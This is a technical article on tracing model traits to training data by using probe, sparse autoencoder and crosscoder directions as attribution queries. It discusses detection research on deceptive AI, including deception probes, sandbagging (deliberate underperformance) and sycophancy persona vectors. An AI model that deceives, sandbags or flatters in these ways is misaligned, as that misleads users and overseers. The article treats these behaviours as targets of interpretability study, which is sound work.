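# Linear probes, sparse autoencoder features and crosscoder features as queries for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

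## Directions in a model's activations, and tracing behaviour to training data

Training data attribution studies which training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers usually start from one output of a language model, such as a dangerous answer to a medical question, and look for the training examples that made it more likely. A newer approach starts from a direction, which is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as flattery or malice, in the model's internal computations. Linear probes learn directions from labelled examples, sparse autoencoders learn them from unlabelled internal data, and crosscoders learn them from the internal data of two models, or several layers of one model, at once. All three techniques assume that models store concepts as directions, and they are less reliable where that assumption fails.

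### Activations and readings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Part of each layer copies information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a sentence contains information about the text before it.

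A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation. The activation's reading along that direction is their dot product, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, with three entries instead of 4,096, the activation (2, −1, 3) has a reading of 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The activation (1, 5, −0.5) has a reading of 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the direction represents flattery, the first reading indicates strong flattery and the second very little. The 5 in the second activation has no effect because the direction's middle entry is zero. Adding twice the direction to the second activation raises its reading from 0.2 to 2.2. Researchers call this steering when they do it while the model is running.

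### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing guarantees that flattery has a direction. The claim that concepts generally do is the linear representation hypothesis, and Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as a weighted sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, each v is a direction of length 1 for one concept, and each a measures how strongly that concept is present. The dot product of x with v₁ equals a₁ plus the sum of the other a's, each multiplied by the overlap between its direction and v₁. If most concepts are absent at any one moment and the directions are nearly at right angles, these extra terms are small and the dot product is close to a₁. The same conditions let a model hold more concepts than it has dimensions, called superposition, although the extra terms add a little interference to every dot product.

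The evidence for such directions is broad but piecemeal. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that found directions for concepts including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and steered the model's writing towards the bridge by strengthening it. Linear probes can miss this kind of structure if they are trained on the wrong labels. In a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by colour, which a human would try first.

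Whether a direction exists also depends on the layer and the concept. The survey cites a study of traits including sycophancy and refusal in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. It cites another in which relations that are frequent in the training data (country and capital) had a linear form, while rarer ones (company and chief executive) did not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can also drift from layer to layer.

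Known counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts have directions. The weak version, that some do, is unfalsifiable because anyone can dismiss a failure as a concept that has no direction. Lee and colleagues propose specifying the model, the location inside it, the concept and the dataset before making any claim. For attribution, success with a refusal direction in one model is therefore only weak evidence that a sycophancy direction will work in another.

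### Where a single direction fails

Days of the week are the standard counterexample to the idea that every feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found them arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for sums like "two days after Monday". A circle lies in a plane, so representing it takes two directions. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a single direction points from the centre to Monday, then Monday reads 1.00 along that direction, Tuesday and Sunday both read 0.62, and Thursday and Friday both read −0.90. The direction detects Monday well enough but cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

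How much this matters depends on whether the points between the days represent anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, so the circle behaves like seven separate states arranged in calendar order. If that is right, the problem is smaller than it first looked, because each day can have its own usable detector and the plane is needed only to represent their order.

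A threshold on a weighted sum of two concept readings can detect some combinations of the concepts but not others. Suppose the readings for concepts A and B are each 0 or 1. Their sum is 2 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum detects "A and B". This is why *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats conjunctions as following automatically from the separate readings. The same method can't detect "exactly one of A and B" (XOR), whatever the weights and threshold. A score above the threshold t would have to mean that exactly one concept is present. With neither present the score is 0, so t must be at least 0. Each concept alone must push the score above t. With both present the score is then above 2t, and therefore above t, when it should be below.

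Adding the readings for A and B can fail to detect even "A and B" if each direction only separates "present" from "absent", with no fixed value for either. A very strong A alone can then score higher than a faint A together with a faint B. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) makes the general point that when concepts are separable only in this way, neither "A and B" nor "A or B" necessarily has a direction.

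*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared linear readouts with readouts that can also multiply two scores together. It measured both by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). Agreement between subject and verb has an XOR-like structure, because both must be singular or both plural. Across three sizes of the Pythia model, linear readouts of agreement scored between 0.733 and 0.755, while multiplying readouts scored between 0.901 and 0.955. The paper also tested a case closer to safety work, the mismatch between a request's risk and the model's response, which occurs when the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The linear readout was meaningfully worse here, at 0.906 against 0.976, but still usable as a detector.

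Adding concept vectors together also loses the information about which concept plays which role. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if a model only added a duck vector to a capybara vector, a duck perched on a capybara would get the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck. The same would be true of a user flattering an assistant and an assistant flattering a user. Models do distinguish such cases. They might do this by storing the same concept along different directions for different roles, in which case a direction found for one role could miss the concept in another. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks work like this.

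### From one token to a whole response

Sycophancy is a property of a whole answer, but a direction gives a separate reading at each token, so a 200-token answer yields 200 readings. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) tracked four concepts with linear probes and found that they "wax and wane" as the text grows. Scoring the whole answer therefore requires choosing one token, taking the highest reading, or averaging the readings.

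Averaging the readings over a response requires storing only one vector, because the mean of the readings equals the reading of the mean activation. But averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. If ten flattering tokens each have a reading of 4 and the rest have 0, the mean is 2 in a 20-token response but 0.2 in a 200-token one. Picking one token avoids the dilution but ties the result to what the model is doing at that position. Gupta and colleagues found that the seven day names took up 0.739 of the model's next-token probability at the answer slot of a question about weekdays, but 0.021 at the end of an ordinary sentence that mentioned a weekday. A late-layer activation at the answer slot largely reflects which day to print, while one at the end of the sentence reflects something else. A direction fitted at one kind of position may therefore give misleading readings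 at another.

### Fine-tuning, and the question attribution asks

Much of the attribution work on traits concerns fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows a model's initial training on general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make target responses to a set of prompts more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and raises the probability of the accepted one relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Either method can use low-rank adapters (LoRA) to reduce the number of trainable values. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product the model adds to a chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable values instead of 16.8 million.

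In all these settings, attribution estimates what the model would do if a given training example had been absent. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A number g describes the behaviour, such as the model's loss on a test example, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. The model is trained once on all the data and once without example z, and the contribution of z is the difference between the two values of g. The quantity g is the query, and everything the method finds is relative to it. Under SFT, z is a prompt with its response, while under DPO it is a comparison, so removing it removes a preference between two texts.

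Nobody retrains a large model without each example in turn. Ten thousand examples would need ten thousand retrainings, and several times that to average out the randomness of training. Researchers who have only the finished model cannot do it at all. Wei and colleagues propose that they instead continue training the finished model with and without z and compare the results. This measures how sensitive the model is to z now, which differs slightly from how much z contributed in the past. Methods that need less computation approximate the result using gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would change g. When Wei and colleagues checked these approximations against further training, the simplest ones sometimes did well at first but got worse as training continued. Influence functions, the best-known family, were steadier but never as accurate as the simple methods at their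 peak. A high attribution score is therefore an estimate that needs to be checked by retraining.

### Why one test example is a poor query

Suppose we want to trace sycophancy, and the query is the model's loss on the reply "What a brilliant plan!" That loss is a sum over the reply's tokens, so any training example that makes "brilliant" or "plan" more likely in such a context will score high, including a sincere review of a brilliant novel. An example that teaches the model to drop a correct objection when the user is displeased is just as sycophantic, but it may score low because it shares no words with the query.

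In *Concept Influence*, for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of normal and malicious opinions. When asked about revenge, the model gave violent advice that also touched on identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. With that answer as the query, influence functions pointed to clusters of training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. This is one hand-picked query, but the result is consistent with earlier findings.

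*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) tested how well attribution methods could find the training sentences behind a fact. Its baseline was BM25, a keyword-search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Although BM25 doesn't use the model, Kowal and colleagues report that it could rival or even beat the influence-based methods.

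That result is now four years old, and later work has complicated it. *FASTTRACK* (2024) shows that BM25's success can be shallow. For a query stating that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's second result gave the figure as 95 million, and its precision and recall fell sharply when the text was paraphrased. Gradient methods had a similar weakness. One of them, TracIn, missed training examples that contained the right fact in a question with a different structure. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced an improved gradient method, TrackStar, which did best at finding examples that shifted the model's predictions, but BM25 remained better at finding passages that state the fact outright.

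Those are two different tasks, and the 2022 benchmark scored the one that suits keyword search, since it counted a training sentence as correct if it expressed the same fact. The BM25 result is therefore weaker evidence against influence methods than it first appears. It also gives no reason to expect keyword search to work for traits. A passage that states a fact about a company will usually name the company, so matching words helps find it, but no such words identify a sycophantic passage.

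### A direction as the query

Kowal and colleagues use the same attribution method but change g. They replace the loss on a test answer with the reading along a direction for the trait, then search for training examples that raise or lower that reading. The wording of the test material still matters, because the model needs some text to run on while the reading is taken, but the words of one answer no longer define the target.

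One way this method can fail is that the direction may not track the concept it is named after. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined a probe that ranks scenarios by how likely they are to break a given rule, and refitted it after deleting the rule from the text. Average AUROC rose by 0.003 and did not drop significantly in any of 20 domains, so the probe did not need the rule to rank the scenarios.

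A direction may also track a concept without the model using it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which is whether a linear readout can recover the concept, from its use, which is whether changing the representation changes the output accordingly. A probe's accuracy is evidence only of formation. On the weekday circle, for example, early times shift a weekday's activation towards the day before and late times shift it towards the day after, by up to 6.3 degrees, so the angle contains at least a little information about the hour. Yet when Gupta and colleagues pushed activations along the circle, the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure barely changed. Pushing them along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Attribution that uses the angle as its query could therefore be perfectly accurate and still find no data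 that affects what the model writes about the time.

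## Linear probes: directions learned from labelled examples

A linear probe uses two sets of examples, one with a concept and one without, to find a direction. The practice comes from image recognition. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to distinguish pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures by their activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and they called the vector perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side, a concept activation vector. To measure how the concept affects the output, they moved activations slightly along this vector and recorded how much the network's score for "zebra" changed. Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence uses the same kind of vector to estimate how training data affect the concept.

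### Logistic regression and the difference of means

To fit a probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts and record its activations at one layer. They usually average these over the tokens where the concept should appear, so each text contributes one vector x and a label y. The label is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent.

The choice of tokens affects what a probe learns to detect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on 306 true statements, with the last few words cut off so that each could still end in a lie. Each statement appeared twice as the assistant's words, once after a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that called the assistant honest, and once after one that called it deceptive. They recorded activations only on the statement, because a probe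 trained on the system prompt's activations could just detect the word "deceptive". This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model copies information forward from earlier tokens.

Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability that the concept is present:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

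−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident wrong answers, and the last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. The vector w is the probe's direction, and the classifier's threshold is where w·x + b = 0. Bajwa and Poesio rescaled every entry of the activations to mean 0 and variance 1, and set λ to 10. Using such a probe on unscaled activations requires dividing each weight by the original standard deviation of its entry.

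The difference of means needs no training at all. If μ⁺ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept and μ⁻ the mean of those without it, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also give a corrected version of the difference of means θ. It is Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the two groups, which records how the entries vary together. This is the linear discriminant, a classifier from the 1930s. They prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, logistic regression finds this same direction, which can differ from the direction of θ.

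### Two probes that disagree

Suppose activations have only two entries, one horizontal and one vertical. Examples without the concept average (0, 0) and examples with it average (2, 0). Within each group both entries have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so examples with a high vertical entry tend to have a high horizontal entry too. The mean difference points along (1, 0). For the linear discriminant,

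Σ⁻¹θ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] × (2, 0) ≈ (5.6, −4.4)

| Activation | Score along the mean difference (1, 0) | Score along the linear discriminant (5.6, −4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), average without the concept | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0), average with the concept | 2 | 11.1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −8.9 |
| (1.6, 2) | 1.6 | 0 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 7.2 |

With each threshold set halfway between the two averages (1 for the mean difference, about 5.6 for the discriminant), the two probes classify each of the last two activations differently and rank the pair in opposite orders.

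The vertical entry has the same average in both groups, so it does not indicate the concept by itself, but it helps to interpret the horizontal entry. Among examples without the concept, the horizontal entry averages 1.6 when the vertical entry is 2, so the activation (1.6, 2) is typical of that group. The discriminant accounts for this correlation between the entries, unlike the mean difference. If both groups follow normal distributions, the discriminant misclassifies about 5% of examples and the mean difference about 16%.

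The better classifier isn't necessarily the better query for attribution. With the discriminant as the query, a training example that lowers the vertical entry by 1 gets as much credit as one that raises the horizontal entry by 0.8, even though the two groups have the same average vertical entry. The example that lowers the vertical entry would get no credit if the query were the mean difference. If the model represents the concept along the horizontal axis, using the discriminant would lead researchers to some training data unrelated to the concept.

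### Persona vectors

Labelling thousands of replies as malicious or flattering is tedious, so in 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a recipe in which the model writes its own examples. They called the resulting directions persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps and apply them to traits including evil and sycophancy:

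1. Write opposed instructions, some asking the model to show the trait and others asking it to avoid it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five phrasings of the instruction for each trait and combined each with 20 questions.
2. Generate responses under both kinds of instruction.
3. Ask a second model to act as a judge and score each response from 0 to 100, both for the intended behaviour and for coherence. Discard the responses that score too low on either.
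4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, then over all the responses of each kind, and subtract one mean from the other.
5. Choose the layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 or 20, because Chen and colleagues had found that steering such traits worked best in the middle-to-late layers.

The result is a difference-of-means vector. Without the judge, responses in which the model ignored its instruction would bring the two means closer together and weaken the vector. Chen and colleagues gave the instructions as system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also studied models that had not yet learned to follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex instead and let the model continue the text.

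Choosing the layer by steering gives some early evidence that the direction affects behaviour, which choosing it by the probe's accuracy does not. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

A persona vector represents the version of a trait brought out by the instructions used to extract it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil responses in their data by motive and found that few involved wounded pride or moral conviction. They also found that the sycophantic responses rarely consisted of validating the user's emotions. They suggest that the extraction prompts partly explain this. A researcher who used that sycophancy vector to search for the training data behind excessive emotional validation might therefore find the wrong data or none.

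### What a probe can express

A probe's main advantage is that it can target any concept for which somebody can write contrasting examples, and it needs few of them. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine. The researcher also chooses the concept before looking at the training data, so nobody has to interpret the direction afterwards. A later section covers how persona vectors can be used to score training data.

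A probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to label. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice also made a model express contempt for its users, a sycophancy probe might show no change, and nobody would think to fit a contempt probe until a user complained. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this limitation by learning directions without labels.

Both recipes also return a direction for any labels, including meaningless ones. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of pictures produces a concept vector. They therefore retrained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its effect on the output was consistent across runs. This rules out vectors that are noise, but it doesn't show that a consistent vector represents the concept it is named after.

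### Confounds

Suppose that the sycophantic replies in a probe's training data are also more enthusiastic than the honest ones. If the model represents both properties as directions, the difference of means contains both:

θ = (difference in sycophancy) × v_sycophancy + (difference in enthusiasm) × v_enthusiasm

Attribution with θ as the query would then give credit to training examples that only make the model more cheerful. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear pinstriped suits.

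The remedy is to write examples in which the confound doesn't follow the label. In matched pairs, anything the two examples share cancels when their activations are subtracted. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data also separate agreement from sycophancy. In each example a professor states a belief, and the sycophantic reply agrees even though the belief is false. If all the honest replies disagreed, a probe that detected only agreement would score perfectly. So in 29% of the honest examples the professor is right and the assistant agrees, and such a probe would misclassify them.

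Marks and Tegmark had the same problem with probes for truth. In their statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. In statements with "not", the correlation was −0.63, because a model gives "France" a high probability after "Paris" even in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Training a probe on both kinds of statement makes it less likely to learn probability instead of truth, and in their tests this improved accuracy on other datasets.

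This remedy works only for confounds that somebody has noticed. Persona vectors are particularly vulnerable to confounds because the model writes one set of responses under an instruction to behave badly and the other under an instruction to behave well, so the two sets may differ in more than the trait. For example, playing a villain on request may involve a representation of role-play that a model fine-tuned on harmful data doesn't need. If so, subtracting the means leaves that representation in the vector.

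### Memorisation and control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task instead of finding a concept in the model. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 points, whatever their labels. Bajwa and Poesio's 306 statements gave at most 612 deception examples, so a probe trained on them could fit them perfectly whether or not the model represents deception. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on examples outside the training set.

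Even then, words that recur in both sets can help the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's score on real parts of speech was practically the same as the linear probe's, but it was much weaker evidence that ELMo represented them.

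*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks, arguing that rewarding selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though a more powerful probe might give a more faithful picture of the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the model's own representation. It obtained 74.48% on random tags with a prompt-based method that had appeared highly selective in the paper's other tests.

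For a trait, the nearest equivalent to a control task is to shuffle the labels of whole responses, fit the probe again and compare the scores. This shows whether the real labels are related to the model's activations, but a probe that detected enthusiasm instead of the trait would also pass if enthusiasm correlated with the labels. No control task tests whether the model uses what the probe finds.

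### New kinds of text

Examples held out from the same dataset share its quirks, so testing a probe on data from another source is more demanding. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise deception in role-play. They then tested it on two insider-trading datasets, where its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706, and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The AUROC on sandbagging was 0.606, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

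The model did represent the information needed for classification, since probes trained directly on each new dataset scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when Yoo and Skapars limited them to 100 axes taken from the role-play activations. The original probe had evidently relied on features specific to the role-play data. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model select the axes whose descriptions seemed likely to generalise. Restricting a probe trained on role-play to those axes raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. They did not test whether changing activations along the selected axes altered the model's behaviour.

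Broader training data can help more. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile because their training data were narrow. Training on examples in several styles raised mean AUROC to 0.979–0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. But Yoo and Skapars's sandbagging result involves a new reason to deceive, which is a larger change than a new style of deception.

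Attribution is likely to involve applying a probe to data very different from the examples used to fit it. For example, researchers may fit a persona vector on short conversations and then apply it to training data made of code, mathematics or medical advice. Testing on held-out domains can reveal a failure if those domains resemble the training data under investigation, so testing on more chat data isn't enough for a trait that appears in code.

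### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

In controlled tests, probes in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered properties with high accuracy from models trained on tasks that didn't require those properties. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows one way the fitting method can produce a direction that the model doesn't use.

They studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Along each of the uncorrelated axes on which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

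weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ again penalises large weights. Suppose that one axis has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, while another is almost constant, with variance 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the almost constant axis dominates the direction. If λ/n is 1, they become 0.2 and about 0.0001.

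Emneby and colleagues tested such directions in Llama-2-7B by taking the activation for one person's name and replacing its value along the direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction, the model's predicted decade of birth should change to the other person's. With the unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained specifically to change the output. Yet the unpenalised probe predicted birth years with lower error than the penalised one on the data used for fitting.

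This probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out names, so testing on them would have revealed the problem. The same kind of test would have missed it in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, where the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one but had almost no effect on the output. They recommend choosing the penalty by its causal effect. Their theory covers only probes for numerical targets, while most probes are logistic, and they tested only one large model.

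Even a statistically significant probe can find a direction that is useless for changing behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports probes for a model's tendency to give in and flip its answer. Removing a direction with a score of 0.632, well above what shuffled labels produced, had no effect, and neither did removing one with a score of 0.710. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. These results come from three models, which are too few to set a threshold.

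### Steering as a check

Steering can test whether a direction affects behaviour. Marks and Tegmark steered models with probe directions on true and false statements about Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. On their measure of the effect, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a logistic regression direction trained on statements about cities scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. The difference of means scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

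The two-entry example suggests a reason. Scaled in the same way, the discriminant moves the average example without the concept from (0, 0) to about (1.2, −1.0). The horizontal entry rises by well under the 2 units that separate the groups, and the vertical entry falls by about 1, although the groups have the same average there.

Bajwa and Poesio tested whether this pattern holds more widely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering the model on both. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. The difference of means is a sensible default for an attribution query, but for sycophancy it makes sense to test both methods by steering before choosing one.

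Steering tests need held-out domains as much as detection tests do, because a direction can pass by tracking a property correlated with the intended one. Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction to text that made no factual claims and had either likely or unlikely endings. It was a poor truth probe on many datasets, yet its difference-of-means version scored 0.70 at making LLaMA-2-13B label false statements as true. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements used for this test, so success there couldn't show whether the direction represented truth or probability.

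Large pushes can also produce activations that never occur naturally and set off computations the model wouldn't otherwise perform. Replacing one example's reading with another's, as Emneby and colleagues did, reduces this risk. The measure of success matters too. Bajwa and Poesio found that tests of whether a push changes how the model judges a text can conflict with tests of whether it makes the model show the behaviour.

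### Ablation as a check

Ablation removes a direction to see whether the behaviour weakens:

x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

After this step, every activation reads zero along w. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used this idea to test whether language models need information such as parts of speech. Removing one direction may leave some information about the concept behind. In the two-entry example, removing the discriminant direction leaves the group averages 1.25 apart along the remaining axis, so a new probe would still reach an AUROC of about 0.75 if the groups follow normal distributions. A behaviour that survived this ablation could therefore still depend on the concept. Removing the mean difference (1, 0) instead makes the two averages identical.

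*Amnesic Probing* fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what is left, and repeats the process. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, cite earlier evidence that repeated removal makes random changes to the activations, so a drop in performance may come from those changes rather than from losing the information the probes found. They found two alternatives more precise. Mean projection removes the difference between the group means, and LEACE erases the linearly readable information while changing the activations as little as possible.

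According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether the behaviour depends on it, while inserting activations from another example tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Even a precise ablation is only the first kind of test. A sycophancy direction might pass the insertion test but fail the removal test because the model has another route to the same flattering answer. A query along this direction would then miss training data that strengthened the other route.

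## Sparse autoencoder features: directions learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few directions in a large learned set. Nobody chooses which concepts the directions represent, so researchers have to work that out after training, and some concepts they care about may have no direction in the set.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

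The encoder turns an activation x into a list z with one number for each feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is the direction used to detect one feature. The encoder takes the dot product of x with every row, adds a bias to each result and applies f, which sets most of the results to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the output. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's value and sums the results. This has the same form as the weighted sum in the linear representation hypothesis, except that the SAE has to learn the directions.

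In the original version, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly without separating any concepts. SAEs usually keep every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise shrinking the values of z and lengthening the directions would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

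In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32 features per dimension, or 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. Training each SAE took about 12 hours on a single GPU and 500 million tokens of web text. Researchers can also download SAEs from open suites such as Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, which covers Llama-3.1-8B. The website Neuronpedia hosts labels for many Gemma Scope features.

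### Ways of making features sparse

As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes the value of every active feature too low. If a feature matches a concept exactly and the concept is present at strength a, the SAE minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the feature's value. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 gets a value of 0.9.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values for each token. This avoids the shrinkage but gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of features. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With K = 40 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 40,000 largest values, so one token might use 60 features and another 20.

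JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the rule as f(v) = v if v ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. The loss penalises the number of active features (L0) instead of the sum of their values. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that this penalty controls only the average rate at which features fire. Some features can fire on more than a tenth of all tokens if others fire rarely enough to compensate, and these frequent features are often hard to interpret. Adding a term to the loss for the square of each feature's firing rate removed most of these frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

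### Interference between two features

Suppose an SAE has learned the decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation equals d₂. Concept 2 is then present at strength 1 and concept 1 is absent. The activation's dot product with d₂ is 1, but its dot product with d₁ is 0.6, because the two directions are not orthogonal. The table shows what happens if the encoder rows equal the decoder directions and the decoder's bias is zero.

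| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reconstruction of (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.6 | 1.0 | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Bias of −0.6, negative values set to 0 | 0 | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| TopK, K = 1 | 0 | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The bias of −0.6 removes the interference from feature 1, but it also lowers the correct value of feature 2 by 0.6. JumpReLU removes the interference without changing feature 2, if its threshold is above 0.6. TopK works equally well here, but with K = 1 it would drop one of the concepts if both were present.

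### Encoder and decoder queries

Encoder rows don't have to equal decoder directions, and in trained SAEs they generally differ. With only two concepts, the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) would give both strengths correctly without any threshold. The row for concept 1 subtracts enough of the vertical entry to cancel the overlap with d₂. An SAE with more features than dimensions can't cancel every overlap this way, so it needs thresholds as well.

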